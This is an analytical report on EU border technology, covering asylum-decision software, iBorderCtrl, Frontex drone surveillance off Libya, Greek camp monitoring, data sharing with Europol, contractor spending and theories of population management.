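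The government says it trains staff to resist automation bias. The researcher Derya Özkul objects that the training material for the dialect tool does not explain the technology's limits.

Experiments in other settings suggest that people do not inevitably defer to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three studies in 2023 in which people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants in the third, made simulated decisions with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But in one of the studies they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. An asylum official who already doubts an applicant might likewise accept an unfavourable dialect result and ignore a favourable one.

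Office rules can also encourage officials to agree with the software. The documents that Privacy International obtained indicated that officials had to give a written reason for rejecting an IPIC recommendation but not for accepting one. Officials may therefore accept a recommendation to avoid the extra paperwork, even if they don't trust the software.

The Home Office could test directly whether caseworkers defer to the summaries by planting known errors in some summaries of closed cases and counting how many caseworkers notice. This would be cheap and would harm no applicant, but the department's published evaluation includes no such test.

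### The lie detector that never went to work

iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded project mentioned earlier, would have gone much further than any of these tools. Travellers were to answer questions at home from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their faces. Software would look for tiny movements that supposedly betray a lie, and a real guard would see the resulting risk score when they reached the border. *Programming the machine*, an academic article on the project, argues that such a system inevitably reproduces assumptions about gender, race and sexuality, because people decide what honest behaviour looks like when they train it.

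The evidence that the lie-detection software worked was thin. In an early test with 32 people, some of whom were told to lie, it judged about three-quarters of answers correctly. Even if it were that accurate at a real border, a check on 10,000 travellers, 100 of whom were lying, would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest people. People who lie because a researcher asks them to may also behave differently from frightened travellers who are telling the truth. ZNetwork's *Big Brother on the Border* recounts that when a reporter from The Intercept tried the system, it wrongly judged up to four of her 16 answers to be lies.

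Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency in 2019 for documents from the publicly funded project. In December 2021, the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. It found that the agency had wrongly withheld some of the material but could withhold much of the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer sought fuller disclosure, but the Court of Justice rejected his appeal in September 2023.

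iBorderCtrl never got beyond trials, so it is evidence of little except what the EU was willing to fund and keep partly secret. It is a poor example of what happens to asylum seekers, and critics who use it that way could cite the German phone searches instead.

### What the 92 studies can show

The essay in Bot Populi contains a similar criticism of the 92 studies it maps. Of these, 25 (27 per cent) cited iBorderCtrl, slightly less than the "nearly one-third" given in the essay's conclusion.

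The essay reviews studies found by searching three academic databases for texts that combined terms for migrants, automated technology and Europe. More came from Google Scholar, the studies' own references, and reports by human rights organisations and research institutes. This is a reasonable way to find out what researchers have written about, and it supports the complaint that too few studies, only 35, look closely at one tool.

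The catalogue of 62 claimed uses, which mainly affected asylum applicants, is weaker evidence. Each use counts once, whether it is a short trial or a system that handles every case in a country, so the count cannot show how many people a tool affects or how often it changes a decision.

The search terms may also have skewed the result. The essay's examples of its terms for migrants are "refugee", "asylum" and "migration", which would find studies of asylum more easily than studies of student visas. The catalogue also relied heavily on earlier work by Özkul, and researchers and human rights groups have good reason to concentrate on asylum seekers, who have the most to lose. The pattern may well be real, since the German tools fit it closely, but confirming it would require a register of the systems governments run and the number of people each one processes.

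## How are borders and camps watched?

The software described so far checks people who have applied for something or are standing in front of an official. Authorities use border surveillance to find people who have done neither, such as the passengers of a boat that left Libya during the night. They use camp surveillance to monitor asylum seekers after they arrive. Computers do part of the searching at sea, but what happens to the passengers depends largely on whom Frontex staff decide to alert.

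### From a radar echo to a patrol boat

The Sudanese man reached Sicily because a rescue ship found his boat. Suppose it was a 12-metre rubber dinghy, which, unlike a large ship, doesn't broadcast its identity and position by radio. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which supplies Frontex with satellite services, uses radar to look for boats of up to 15 metres that report no position. EMSA can also compare satellite detections with ships' signals. An object without a signal may be a dinghy or a fishing boat with its transmitter switched off.

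A program can pick out a boat on a radar image without machine learning, by its brightness against the sea, although developers can also train a neural network to do it. Matching the image to ship signals only requires comparing times and positions. EMSA also offers automated alerts about ships' behaviour, based on fixed rules that its users set. Frontex uses maps of past traffic from EMODnet, a European marine data network, to spot ships that stray from the usual routes.

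A plane or drone then takes a closer look. Frontex hires a Heron 1, a large Israeli-built drone, to patrol from Malta. It had flown 10,000 hours there by March, according to a company announcement (ASDNews, *Over 10k Flight Hours*, 2026). A newer Heron 2 patrols the 350 kilometres of sea between Libya and Crete. Most of what the aircraft detect is harmless. Frontex (2026) counted about 7,900 detections in more than 5,060 flight hours by late May, and one flight off Cabo Verde picked up 73 contacts, none of them suspicious.

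Border agencies are also using smaller drones to cover areas that other surveillance misses. Between May and July 2026, Frontex and the Italian Coast Guard flew two from a patrol ship. According to Unmanned Airspace, they gave the crew a live view far beyond what was visible from the deck. On land, towers with cameras and radar monitor stretches of border such as the Evros river between Greece and Turkey. Frontex's *2025 in brief* describes a trial with the Bulgarian border police that covered more than 8,000 square kilometres, using long-range drones and smaller ones for closer checks. In October, the EU added €130 million for border drones, according to Euronews' *EU adds €130 million to drone funding in border security push* (2026).

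Authorities use Eurosur, the European Border Surveillance System, to share what they find. It has linked national border authorities with Frontex since December 2013. Each country has a coordination centre that maintains a picture of its own section of the border, and Frontex maintains a European one. Eurosur is only for exchanging information, not for deciding what anyone should do with it. The Commission now also wants coordination centres in partner countries outside the EU. In *New action plan for more Frontex and "crisis response"*, Monroy (2026) suspects that it has Tunisia and Libya in mind.

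Staff in Warsaw watch the aircraft's live video and decide when to raise the alarm and whom to tell (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Frontex says it immediately alerts the national rescue centres in Italy, Malta, Libya and Tunisia when it sees a boat in distress. It sends a mayday, which every ship nearby can hear, only if lives are in immediate danger. Sometimes nobody comes to help. If an Italian ship or a charity reaches the boat first, its passengers will probably land in Europe, but a Libyan patrol boat will take them back to Libya.

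### Flights and interceptions off Libya

The most detailed study of these alerts is *Airborne Complicity*, which the Geneva research group Border Forensics produced with Human Rights Watch in 2022. Frontex does not publish a list of the aircraft it charters, so the researchers first had to identify them. They bought tracking data for May 2020 to September 2022 and looked for loops and sharp turns, which suggest that a crew had spotted something. They compared the flights with records of crossings, deaths and interceptions from UN agencies, the Maltese government, Frontex's incident database and a classified EU report.

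They also reconstructed one day, 30 July 2021, in detail. Human Rights Watch gives this sequence for two of the boats:

| Time (GMT) | Wooden boat, about 20 people | Rubber dinghy, about 120 people |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20 | The drone turns sharply and loops, probably over the boat | |
| About 06:30 | | Alarm Phone, a hotline for people in distress at sea, alerts Italy, Malta and rescue charities |
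| 08:00 | The drone loops again, where the boat would by then have been | |
| 09:44 | | A passenger says the Libyan Coast Guard has phoned to ask for their position |
| 12:03 | | The drone loops near the dinghy's likely position |
| 12:28 | The crew of the charity ship Sea-Watch 3 see a Libyan patrol boat intercepting it | |
| 14:15 | | A Sea-Watch plane finds an empty, deflated dinghy |

The wooden boat is the more troubling case. It was in international waters, inside the area where Malta coordinates rescues, and the Sea-Watch 3 was close enough to help but received no alert. Three commercial ships nearby did not change course, which suggests nobody had alerted them either. The evidence about the dinghy is less clear. Alarm Phone had reported it more than five hours before the drone's loop, and the Libyans were already phoning its passengers, so they might have found it without Frontex.

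Across 2021 and 2022, Libyan forces tended to intercept more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew longer. The correlation is called "moderate" in one part of the study and "moderate-to-strong" in another. It can't show that the flights caused the interceptions, because calm weather makes it easier for boats to leave, for patrols to chase them and for aircraft to fly. Flight hours and interceptions would therefore rise together even if Frontex never passed on a boat's position.

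The incident records are better evidence. The researchers conclude from them that Frontex's aerial intelligence led to the capture of almost a third of the 32,400 people whom Libyan forces took back in 2021. Frontex's own database shows that its aircraft detected five boats on 30 July and that Libyan forces intercepted all five. But the records are incomplete. None of the interception positions in the EU document fits the wooden boat, and four survivors interviewed by Human Rights Watch seem to have been on boats that appear in no official log. Frontex could resolve much of this, but it released only 86 of the thousands of relevant documents it had identified.

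Frontex reported 433 aerial detections in the central Mediterranean in 2021, involving 22,696 people. If each person is counted only once, Libyan forces took back about 10,800 of them (a third of 32,400), or slightly under half. Yet the study finds that aerial detection played very little part in arrivals in Italy and Malta, which leaves about 12,000 people unaccounted for. Aircraft may have counted some boats twice, and Tunisian forces may have stopped others.

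Frontex replies that its flights save lives because crews find boats in distress and pass their positions to rescue centres. This is plausible because an overloaded dinghy can sink before anyone else notices it, and people picked up by a Libyan patrol have at least not drowned. Ships in Frontex operations also rescue people. The Romanian Border Police (2026) report that their crews rescued 414 people in 14 missions off Italy, though that figure does not show how the crews located the boats.

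The study found no correlation between flight time and the death rate, which is weak evidence against Frontex's claim. Many deaths at sea go unrecorded or have no known date, so a real benefit could easily fail to show up in the data.

Frontex's choice of whom to alert is harder to defend. Between January 2020 and April 2022, it sent 21 maydays in the central Mediterranean, or about one for every 48 detections if its aircraft detected boats at the 2021 rate throughout that period. Frontex can argue that most boats it sees are still afloat and that international rules require it to contact the responsible rescue centre. It could contact that centre and also send a mayday, which would reach ships that could take the passengers to a safe port. All four survivors said Libyan crews had beaten them or others on board.

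The Italian news site Il Post reached a similar conclusion in *Nel Mediterraneo ormai i migranti si respingono con i droni* (2025), which describes a Frontex system that bypasses rescue charities and helps Libya and Tunisia intercept migrants more effectively.

### Do watched routes become deadlier?

Critics often argue that surveillance pushes people onto more dangerous routes rather than stopping them from travelling. The most detailed recent evidence comes from the English Channel, where researchers at the University of Bristol and Border Forensics spent a year studying deaths on small boats. They used French coastguard records, British government figures and data from activists in northern France.

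According to Civil MRCC's *How “stopping the boats” kills*, which summarises the study, fatal incidents rose sharply from the summer of 2023, even though fewer dinghies were crossing and fewer people were arriving. The deaths also happened nearer the French coast than before, as passengers were crushed in overcrowded dinghies or drowned during chaotic launches.

According to the study, surveillance contributed to this. Officials present the surveillance flights mainly as support for rescue, but most flights helped direct police patrols on the beaches or gathered evidence for prosecutions. Faster detection gave smugglers less time to launch, which encouraged overcrowding and new tactics. More police on the beaches also led smugglers to use "taxi boats", which are already afloat when passengers board.

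The case against the policy as a whole is fairly strong, but the effect of the aircraft is difficult to isolate. The researchers describe the effects as "entangled". Governments were also disrupting the supply of dinghies, and a shortage of boats would cause overcrowding even without aerial surveillance. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets during launches, which caused panic regardless of how the police had been alerted.

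It is unclear whether surveillance has pushed more migrants towards Crete. Arrivals there tripled to about 20,000 in 2025, while irregular crossings into the EU as a whole fell by 26 per cent, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The crossing from Libya is much longer and more dangerous than the one from Turkey to the nearby Greek islands. The report attributes the increase to wars and instability in Africa, and to smugglers' growing use of eastern Libya. The extra surveillance around Crete is also partly a response to the arrivals, so finding more drones where more people cross does not show that drones moved them there.

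Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. Detections on the route from West Africa to the Canary Islands fell by 78 per cent in the first four months of 2026, shortly after Frontex began flying from Cabo Verde. The flights may not be the reason, since Frontex's *Irregular border crossings into the EU down 37% in the first half* (2026) attributes the overall decline to cooperation with partner countries and measures that stop boats from leaving. If so, changes in policing on African beaches could also explain why people switch routes.

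Weather also makes the death figures harder to interpret. The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, recorded at least 2,185 deaths and disappearances in the Mediterranean in 2025, and another 606 by 24 February 2026. The daily average for early 2026 was nearly twice that for 2025, at a time of year when Frontex expects fewer crossings because of bad weather. One storm or large shipwreck can change these figures far more than a new drone would.

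A better test would measure deaths per attempted crossing before and after the aircraft arrived, in similar weather, and compare the change with that on a route where surveillance stayed the same. The result could still mislead, because aircraft also help to count the attempts. If a new drone spots boats that nobody would have noticed before, the number of known attempts rises and the route appears safer, even though just as many people are dying.

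### Cameras and fingerprints in Greek camps

Greece's migration ministry runs two surveillance systems in the camps for asylum seekers on the Greek islands. Centaur uses cameras inside and around the camps, with software that analyses people's behaviour and alerts staff. Hyperion controls the gates by checking the fingerprints of residents, camp employees and aid organisations' staff.

Of the two systems, only Centaur is meant to interpret what people are doing. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group, describes Centaur's software as AI behavioural analytics. Such software usually relies on machine learning to recognise people and movements in video. Hyperion only matches biometrics at a gate, but it could affect a resident's daily life more. If the fingerprint reader can't match a resident's worn fingertips, she presumably has to wait for a guard before she can leave to see a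 lawyer or come back to sleep.

The Hellenic Data Protection Authority began looking into Centaur at the end of 2021, and Homo Digitalis and other organisations then asked it to investigate both systems. In April 2024, the authority fined the ministry €175,000 and ordered it to comply with data protection law. According to a summary by the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, the ministry had failed to cooperate with the inquiry. The ministry's impact assessments, the risk studies that the law requires before such systems start, were also "substantially incomplete and limited in scope".

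The incomplete assessment means that the ministry had not properly worked out whether the cameras might lead to wrong judgements about people, though it does not prove that they do. This matters more in a camp than in most public places, because an asylum seeker who leaves to avoid the cameras may lose her accommodation, and she depends on the same ministry for a decision on her claim.

### What Frontex learns from interviews

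Frontex officers also question some people soon after they arrive about their journey, their reasons for leaving and the smugglers they used. Frontex calls these debriefing interviews and deployed more than 800 officers to conduct them in 2024. It told reporters that the interviews were voluntary and anonymous, according to WTOP's *EU data authority launches probe into Frontex migrant interview breaches* (2023).

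The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) disputed both points after auditing Frontex in October 2022. Its *Audit Report on the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex)* (2023) explains that officers left out interviewees' names, but some reports contained enough about the person and the journey to identify the interviewee. The EDPS also doubted that someone in detention could freely refuse to talk. Interviewees might also incriminate themselves. A man who mentions steering the dinghy for an hour, for example, may not know that prosecutors could treat him as a smuggler.

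Interviewees also named other people, and Frontex sent the reports to Europol automatically. By law, Frontex could share a suspect's details only if this was strictly necessary for Europol's work, but it did not check whether it was. According to *Frontex unlawfully shared thousands of people’s personal data with Europol* (2025), an investigation by Solomon and three other European media outlets, Frontex sent 4,397 reports between 2020 and 2022, and Europol processed data on 937 suspects from them. The grounds for suspicion could be very weak, since officers recorded people whom an interviewee had only heard of, or had named out of fear or in the hope of some benefit.

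Helena Maleno, a Spanish-based activist who alerts authorities to migrants in distress at sea, found three Frontex reports in a police file that linked her to smuggling. Spanish police had obtained them from a Europol database. A Spanish prosecutor dropped the case in 2017, but the police had passed the file to Morocco, where a judge questioned her about the reports. A Moroccan court acquitted her in 2019. The Spanish police also had other material, so the Frontex reports may not have started the case.

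Both agencies say the information helps them understand smuggling networks and prosecute the people behind them. This aim is legitimate, since smugglers send people to sea in barely seaworthy boats and passengers are often the only witnesses, but it did not require automatic transfers.

Frontex stopped these transfers to Europol five days after the EDPS adopted its audit report in May 2023. Partly for that reason, the EDPS (2025) issued only a reprimand, although it called the breach severe. Europol now has to make a specific request and justify it. By May 2025, Frontex's data protection officer had approved only four of 18 such requests, which suggests that many of the earlier transfers would have failed the same check. Europol would not tell Solomon whether it would delete the data it had already received.

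The interviews continue, and Frontex's Consultative Forum, which advises the agency on fundamental rights, still has concerns about them, according to World Border Security Congress' *Frontex Consultative Forum publishes its 13th annual report*. On 27 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new Frontex law that would expand the agency's force to 30,000 officers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (2026).

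The Protect Not Surveil coalition, which campaigns against surveillance of migrants, analyses the proposal in EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026). On its reading, the law would give the interviews an explicit legal basis and let Europol routinely consult the personal data Frontex collects. It would also allow personal data, such as facial images, into Eurosur in cases the proposal calls exceptional. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

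## Who pays for these systems, and who gains from them?

Taxpayers pay for most of these systems, largely through the EU budget. Much of the money passes through eu-LISA and Frontex to private companies, which build the databases, supply the matching software and fly the drones. National governments, airlines and travellers pay further costs that don't appear in the EU's accounts.

### From the EU budget to the contractors

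In its accounts for 2025, eu-LISA recorded revenue of €357.6 million, of which €338.9 million came from the EU. The four Schengen countries outside the EU contributed the remaining €18.7 million. The agency's operational expenses were €257.3 million, more than five times the €47 million it spent on staff.

The EU also gives money to national governments, which buy scanners, gates and software for their own borders, and to Frontex, which hires aircraft and pays for deportation flights.

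Jones, Valdivia and Kilpatrick (2022), writing for Statewatch, calculated that eu-LISA and Frontex signed contracts worth €1.9 billion with companies between 2014 and 2020. eu-LISA accounted for €1.5 billion and Frontex for €434 million. Spending rose sharply from 2017. Frontex signed more contracts than eu-LISA, but mostly smaller ones. It spent over €100 million on aerial surveillance, including €50 million for drones from Airbus and the Israeli arms company Elbit.

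These totals probably overstate what the agencies paid in those years. They appear to include the full value of framework contracts, which only set a ceiling on later orders. The difference can be large, as it was for the biometric matching contract.

### The biometric matching contract

In April 2020, eu-LISA signed a framework contract with two French companies, the biometrics specialist Idemia and the IT firm Sopra Steria, to build the matching software for the EES and later for the other databases. The contract allows eu-LISA to spend up to €302.55 million, ordering each piece of work separately.

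Patrick Breyer, the MEP who sued over iBorderCtrl, asked what the EU agency eu-LISA had bought. The agency's reply, *Written questions from MEP Patrick Breyer related to contracts for information systems* (2021), lists 19 orders worth a total of €100.5 million as of September 2021. The largest were €23.6 million for infrastructure software, €16.9 million for custom development and testing, and €15.5 million for hardware.

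The service began working with VIS in May 2025, according to eu-LISA, five years after the companies signed. The EES and the new Eurodac have since started using it.

Sharing one service makes some sense because the EU pays to develop the software only once, and any improvement in accuracy helps every database. But each additional database makes the service harder to replace, because a failed changeover would disrupt visas, border crossings and asylum registration all at once.

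Besides fees, the companies gain a valuable reference to show other customers. IDEMIA (2025), which sells to some 600 government bodies, predicted in a press release about the launch that the finished service would be "one of the largest biometric systems in the world".

### A small circle of suppliers

According to eu-LISA's *Annual List of Contracts Signed in 2025*, the agency placed orders worth about €235 million that year under its own framework contracts. Eight groups of companies received four-fifths of this:

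| Work | Companies | Orders in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running platforms and infrastructure | NTT Data, Netcompany-Intrasoft, OTE | €65.5 million |
| Design and quality support | Unisys, Unisystems, Wavestone | €31.7 million |
| Supplying infrastructure | NTT Data, Cancom, Sopra Steria, OTE | €29.8 million |
| Core of the EES | IBM, Eviden (Atos), Leonardo | €15.4 million |
| Software development | Arhs, Sword | €14.5 million |
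| Biometric matching | Idemia, Sopra Steria | €13.4 million |
| Testing | Indra, Westpole | €12.1 million |
| Monitoring and maintaining applications | Accenture, Eviden, Sopra Steria | €5.7 million |

Jones and colleagues call this market an oligopoly, and the 2025 figures support that description. The same companies appear in different groups, with Sopra Steria in three of the eight. Groups led by NTT Data, a Japanese-owned IT firm rather than a biometrics company, received the most money, about €96 million, or two-fifths of the total, mostly for keeping the computers running.

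Border guards in 29 countries need these databases day and night, and few companies have experience of running anything similar. A short list of suppliers therefore doesn't prove that the EU gets a bad deal. The greater danger is lock-in, where a customer cannot change supplier without great cost or disruption.

Jones and colleagues argue that the company that built a database will very probably win the contract to update it. Biometrics makes changing suppliers harder because one company's software generally can't read another's templates. To replace Idemia, eu-LISA would have to create new templates from tens of millions of stored fingerprints and faces, and probably run both systems side by side until it trusted the new one.

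The 2021 letter gives some idea of the cost. Orders labelled as VIS migration, the transfer of that database to the new service, came to about €6 million, a small amount compared with the €302.55 million ceiling. But the work continued for years after the letter. Idemia's predecessor, Morpho, had also worked on VIS, so a move to an unrelated competitor might cost much more.

A customer can reduce lock-in by learning to do the work itself. eu-LISA may have moved in that direction in 2025, when it took on responsibility for maintaining the matching service and the EES, though it could still pay contractors to do the maintenance. Developing the software in-house would require many more engineers, but eu-LISA's 2026 budget provides €58.6 million for staff, almost the same as the €58.4 million budgeted for 2025.

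### Research grants and lobbying

Companies can influence what the EU buys long before it invites bids. *Profit and Protection in EU Markets for Border Control* (Lemberg-Pedersen and Hansen, 2020) describes large security and defence firms that advise on EU research priorities, take part in the resulting projects and later supply the finished systems. For example, the Spanish technology company GMV worked on EU research projects related to Eurosur from 2006 and won Eurosur contracts from Frontex between 2010 and 2018.

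The study also traces meetings from 2015 to 2019 between the Commission and companies such as Airbus, Atos and Leonardo. Some discussions took place in closed workshops and advisory groups. eu-LISA holds industry roundtables, and Frontex holds industry days. Lemberg-Pedersen and Hansen argue that advocates for refugee rights get far less access.

This unequal access is a problem because companies have an interest in presenting political questions as technical ones that their products can answer. But officials who want to buy a complicated system have to ask manufacturers what is possible, and a meeting doesn't show that a company changed a law. Research money doesn't guarantee sales either. iBorderCtrl, for example, failed to find a regular user.

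Researchers could measure the influence of lobbying by comparing companies' written proposals with successive drafts of a law. They could also check whether firms with EU research grants win more tenders than similar firms without them. If they do, the reason may be that the grants paid for better products, which is one of their purposes.

### Costs outside the EU's accounts

When the EES ran late, national governments had to keep their own projects going. Austria's interior ministry had hired the German company secunet on the assumption that the system would start in September 2022. According to Biometric Update's *Rollout delays extend Austria’s EES biometrics contract with secunet again*, the Commission then postponed the launch ten times, and the Austrian project took three years and seven months longer than planned.

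Airlines pay to check visas before departure and to rebook passengers who miss flights because of border queues. Travellers lose time and sometimes have to buy new tickets. No public body appears to add up this spending and lost time, so it is hard to judge whether the EES is worthwhile for Europe as a whole.

### The next long-term budget

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. The European Commission's *EU 2028-2034 proposed budget triples funds for migration, border management* (2025) sets out €81 billion for home affairs:

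| Purpose | Proposed amount |
|---|---|
| Thematic facilities for home affairs, partly to strengthen EU agencies | €25.2 billion |
| Border management | €15.4 billion |
| Migration | €12 billion |
| Frontex | €11.9 billion |
| Internal security | €6.8 billion |
| Europol | €3 billion |
| Other agencies | €6.7 billion |

A total of €74 billion also circulates. It probably leaves out the last line, since the other six add up to €74.3 billion.

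Both totals are much larger than the amounts spent on databases. If eu-LISA's budget stayed at its 2026 level of €320.8 million a year, the agency would receive about €2.2 billion over seven years, less than 3 per cent of the €81 billion. National governments would also buy software with their share, but much of the money would go to staff, vehicles, buildings and asylum services. Frontex's budget alone would double, according to Statewatch's *EU budget proposals*.

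Some published comparisons are unreliable. The Mixed Migration Centre's *AI, surveillance and the privatisation of migration management* puts spending on border policies at €113.3 billion in the current budget (2021 to 2027). That figure can't cover the same spending as the €81 billion for the next budget, because the €81 billion would then be a cut, and the Commission describes a tripling of the main funds.

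Governments have been reducing the proposal since the summer. In June 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, suggested cutting the whole EU budget by 2 per cent. Its plan kept €30.6 billion for migration and border management but reduced a central fund for home affairs from €22.4 billion to €18.8 billion, according to ECRE. ECRE's figures for the original proposal are about 11 per cent lower than the Commission's for what seem to be the same items, probably because the negotiators leave out expected inflation.

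Ireland took over the chair in July and proposed an overall cut of 8 per cent. The European Parliament's negotiators rejected this as a starting point, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026). In November António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed a larger cut of 10 per cent, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). The leaders were still far from a deal on 26 November, according to The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal on union’s €1.5 trillion* (2026).

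The amounts for home affairs were therefore still undecided in early December. According to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre, the governments have agreed among themselves on some of the rules for the migration, border and security funds, and want each country to be free to focus on the objectives most relevant to it. The governments still need the Parliament's consent. The European Council, where the leaders meet, wanted an overall deal by the end of 2026 so that payments could start on time in January 2028.

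### Why does spending keep growing?

Many critics blame the industry. The Mixed Migration Centre essay argues that private companies increasingly set the agenda because governments often can't develop the technology themselves. But in its account, governments first describe migration as a problem, and companies then offer a solution. This suggests that companies increase existing demand rather than create it.

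The political sociologist Didier Bigo puts more weight on security professionals, such as police officers, border guards and the officials who work with them. He argued in 2002 that they compete for budgets and responsibilities, and present migration as a danger that their skills and equipment can manage. On this view, the agencies are responsible for the growth that companies profit from.

A simpler explanation, which the timing supports, is that elected governments respond to voters. Governments accepted the "smart borders" plan only after the events of 2015, and contract spending jumped two years later. Companies had already been promoting border technology for years, so lobbying alone can't explain why spending rose when it did.

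Spending may also grow because each new database has to work with the older ones. The EES needs further development to connect with ETIAS, and eu-LISA plans to deliver a revised VIS in two stages in 2028 and 2029. eu-LISA's 2026 budget allocates €60.5 million, a quarter of operational spending, to linking the databases. Four newer projects, for passenger data, police data exchange, online visas and the screening of irregular arrivals, receive a total of about €25 million. But the total budget is slightly smaller than in 2025, so the systems don't necessarily increase spending every year.

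These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry creates demand | Features appear in companies' proposals before officials ask for them | Governments regularly turn down products that companies promote heavily |
| Agencies expand their remit | Agencies seek new powers even as the original problem shrinks | Ministers impose tasks that agencies did not want |
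| Governments answer voters | Spending rises and falls with public concern | Spending grows at the same rate whatever voters think |
| Systems require more systems | Most new money goes to links, repairs and replacements | Most new money goes to unrelated projects |

In 2025 the Commission proposed to double Frontex's budget, although irregular crossings fell that year. Bigo's theory predicts this, but voter demand could also explain it, since voters may stay worried when arrivals fall or credit tougher borders for the fall. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether Frontex or national ministers first asked for the expansion, and whether the governments whose voters were most worried pushed hardest for it.

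### The Entry/Exit System as a test

eu-LISA hired IBM, Atos and the Italian defence company Leonardo in 2019 to build the core of the EES for €142 million. The value of the contract rose to €212 million in 2021, an increase of almost half, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU sues IBM, Atos and Leonardo over border system delays*. The launch, due in 2022, came three years late.

IBM and Atos contested a fine in 2021, partly by pointing to the pandemic. In 2022 all three companies objected to revised deadlines and criticised eu-LISA's management. In letters described by Kobie (2026) in *EU sues over delays to border control biometrics*, they accused the agency of "ignoring reality" over the deadlines. In December 2025 eu-LISA sued them in Estonia, where it is based, over the late delivery but not the queues that followed. The court had held no hearing by early November 2026, so it remains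 open who was mainly at fault.

The agency eu-LISA fined its contractors and took them to court, which it would hardly have done if they controlled it. It wasn't completely locked in to them either, since a new group of companies took over the work when the contract expired in 2025. But in the same year that it sued, eu-LISA placed €15.4 million of orders with the old group, and it held that group responsible for the project until August 2026. The agency evidently still needed the companies it was suing. The industry as a whole lost little, because the work went to other companies.

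The agency also had reasons to present the system as a success. Biometric Update's *eu-Lisa positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment* (2026) reported that the agency's director called the EES "fully stabilised" in March. Three months later, according to Euronews' *EU warnt* (2026), an EU official warned that stabilising it could take up to two years. Both could be right if the central computers worked well while border posts lacked staff or working kiosks. Bigo's theory fits the director's optimism, but it doesn't explain why governments put up with ten postponements.

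Voter pressure helps explain why governments adopted the EES after 2015. It may also explain why nine of them asked to ease the checks in 2026, when holidaymakers were complaining about the queues.

The project probably survived because other plans depended on it. ETIAS needs the EES as one of its main sources of data, and national governments had already hired suppliers and bought equipment. Each postponement made the system more expensive, but cancelling it would have wasted the money already spent.

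Frontex hires surveillance drones and can let a contract end without having to rebuild a database. If spending on drones keeps rising as fast as spending on databases, technical dependence can't be the main reason for both increases.

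## In what sense do these systems manage populations?

Many scholars argue that governments use border databases to manage populations as well as to judge individual travellers. They can do this by sorting, which means putting each person in a category that affects how officials treat them. They can also do it by steering, which means monitoring a rate, such as the share of Albanian visitors who overstay, and changing the rules to raise or lower it.

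### The main theories

The French philosopher Michel Foucault developed the idea of steering in lectures in Paris in 1978. He argued that a government manages a population by studying its regularities, deciding what level of a problem to tolerate, and acting on the conditions that affect that level. One of his examples was smallpox inoculation, which 18th-century doctors discussed in terms of the risk of death for different groups. *Algorithmic governmentality and social control in migration management* (Maretti and Salvatori, 2026) summarises his concept as the "conduct of conduct", a form of power that guides people's choices without directly forcing them.

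The EU lets Moldovans visit without a visa, but it can suspend this visa exemption for the whole country if refusals of entry and overstays among Moldovans rise sharply.

The sociologist David Lyon argues that surveillance sorts people into categories of worth or risk, and that the category then determines how they are treated. *The politics of big borders* (Metcalfe and Dencik, 2019) illustrates this with three lists proposed by Dennis Broeders and James Hampshire. Border authorities exclude people on the black list and let those on the green list through faster. People on the grey list wait while someone checks them, as an ETIAS applicant will after a hit.

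The political geographer Louise Amoore wrote in 2006 about "biometric borders". If a fingerprint leads to a person's immigration record, officials can do a border check wherever they meet her. Amoore later compared risk scores to financial derivatives, which traders can price without knowing much about the underlying asset. A screening rule could similarly flag the waiter from Tirana for his age, city and job, although no official knows anything against him.

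Didier Bigo describes a "data-banned" population, people whom authorities exclude because of what others like them have done. He thinks even favoured travellers lose something, because they submit to more surveillance and mistake "speed for freedom".

Huub Dijstelbloem and Dennis Broeders argue that databases help create the categories they appear only to record. The old Eurodac, for instance, sorted people into three categories: asylum applicants, irregular entrants, and people found staying irregularly. Two Sudanese brothers who crossed on the same boat could end up in different categories. Dijstelbloem and Broeders call such groups "non-publics" because their members have little chance of recognising one another and objecting together.

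Stephan Scheel's work on visas starts from what migrants do. He argues that they appropriate controls, using the system's own requirements to gain the mobility it is meant to deny them. Fingerprints in the Visa Information System (VIS) make it hard for a refused applicant to try again under another name, but officials can't use them to tell whether an employer's letter is genuine. In later fieldwork in Greece, Metcalfe found that asylum seekers also tried to limit the fingerprint records that other countries could use to send them back there.

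### Overstayers become a list

When guards relied on passport stamps, authorities usually learned of an overstay only if an officer looked for it. The EES can now produce a list of overstayers' names. The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* (2026) found no comparable figures from before the system. Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026) reports that EU migration commissioner Magnus Brunner said in September that the authorities knew exactly who entered, when and where, and who had to leave.

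These systems identify overstayers only approximately. In law, an overstayer is a third-country national who does not meet, or no longer meets, the conditions on the length of a short stay, but the software detects a recorded entry with no recorded exit by the last permitted day.

In *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, Pasola reports that the novelist had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in six months, but that nobody had properly logged her departure from Portugal in May. In October a border officer in Marseille told her that she had overstayed and risked a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she came back before sorting it out. Dozens of readers told Which? similar stories. *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* (Rowland, 2026) describes more Britons who came forward in December.

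This is good evidence for Dijstelbloem and Broeders. Moyes became an overstayer in the database without doing anything that the law calls overstaying.

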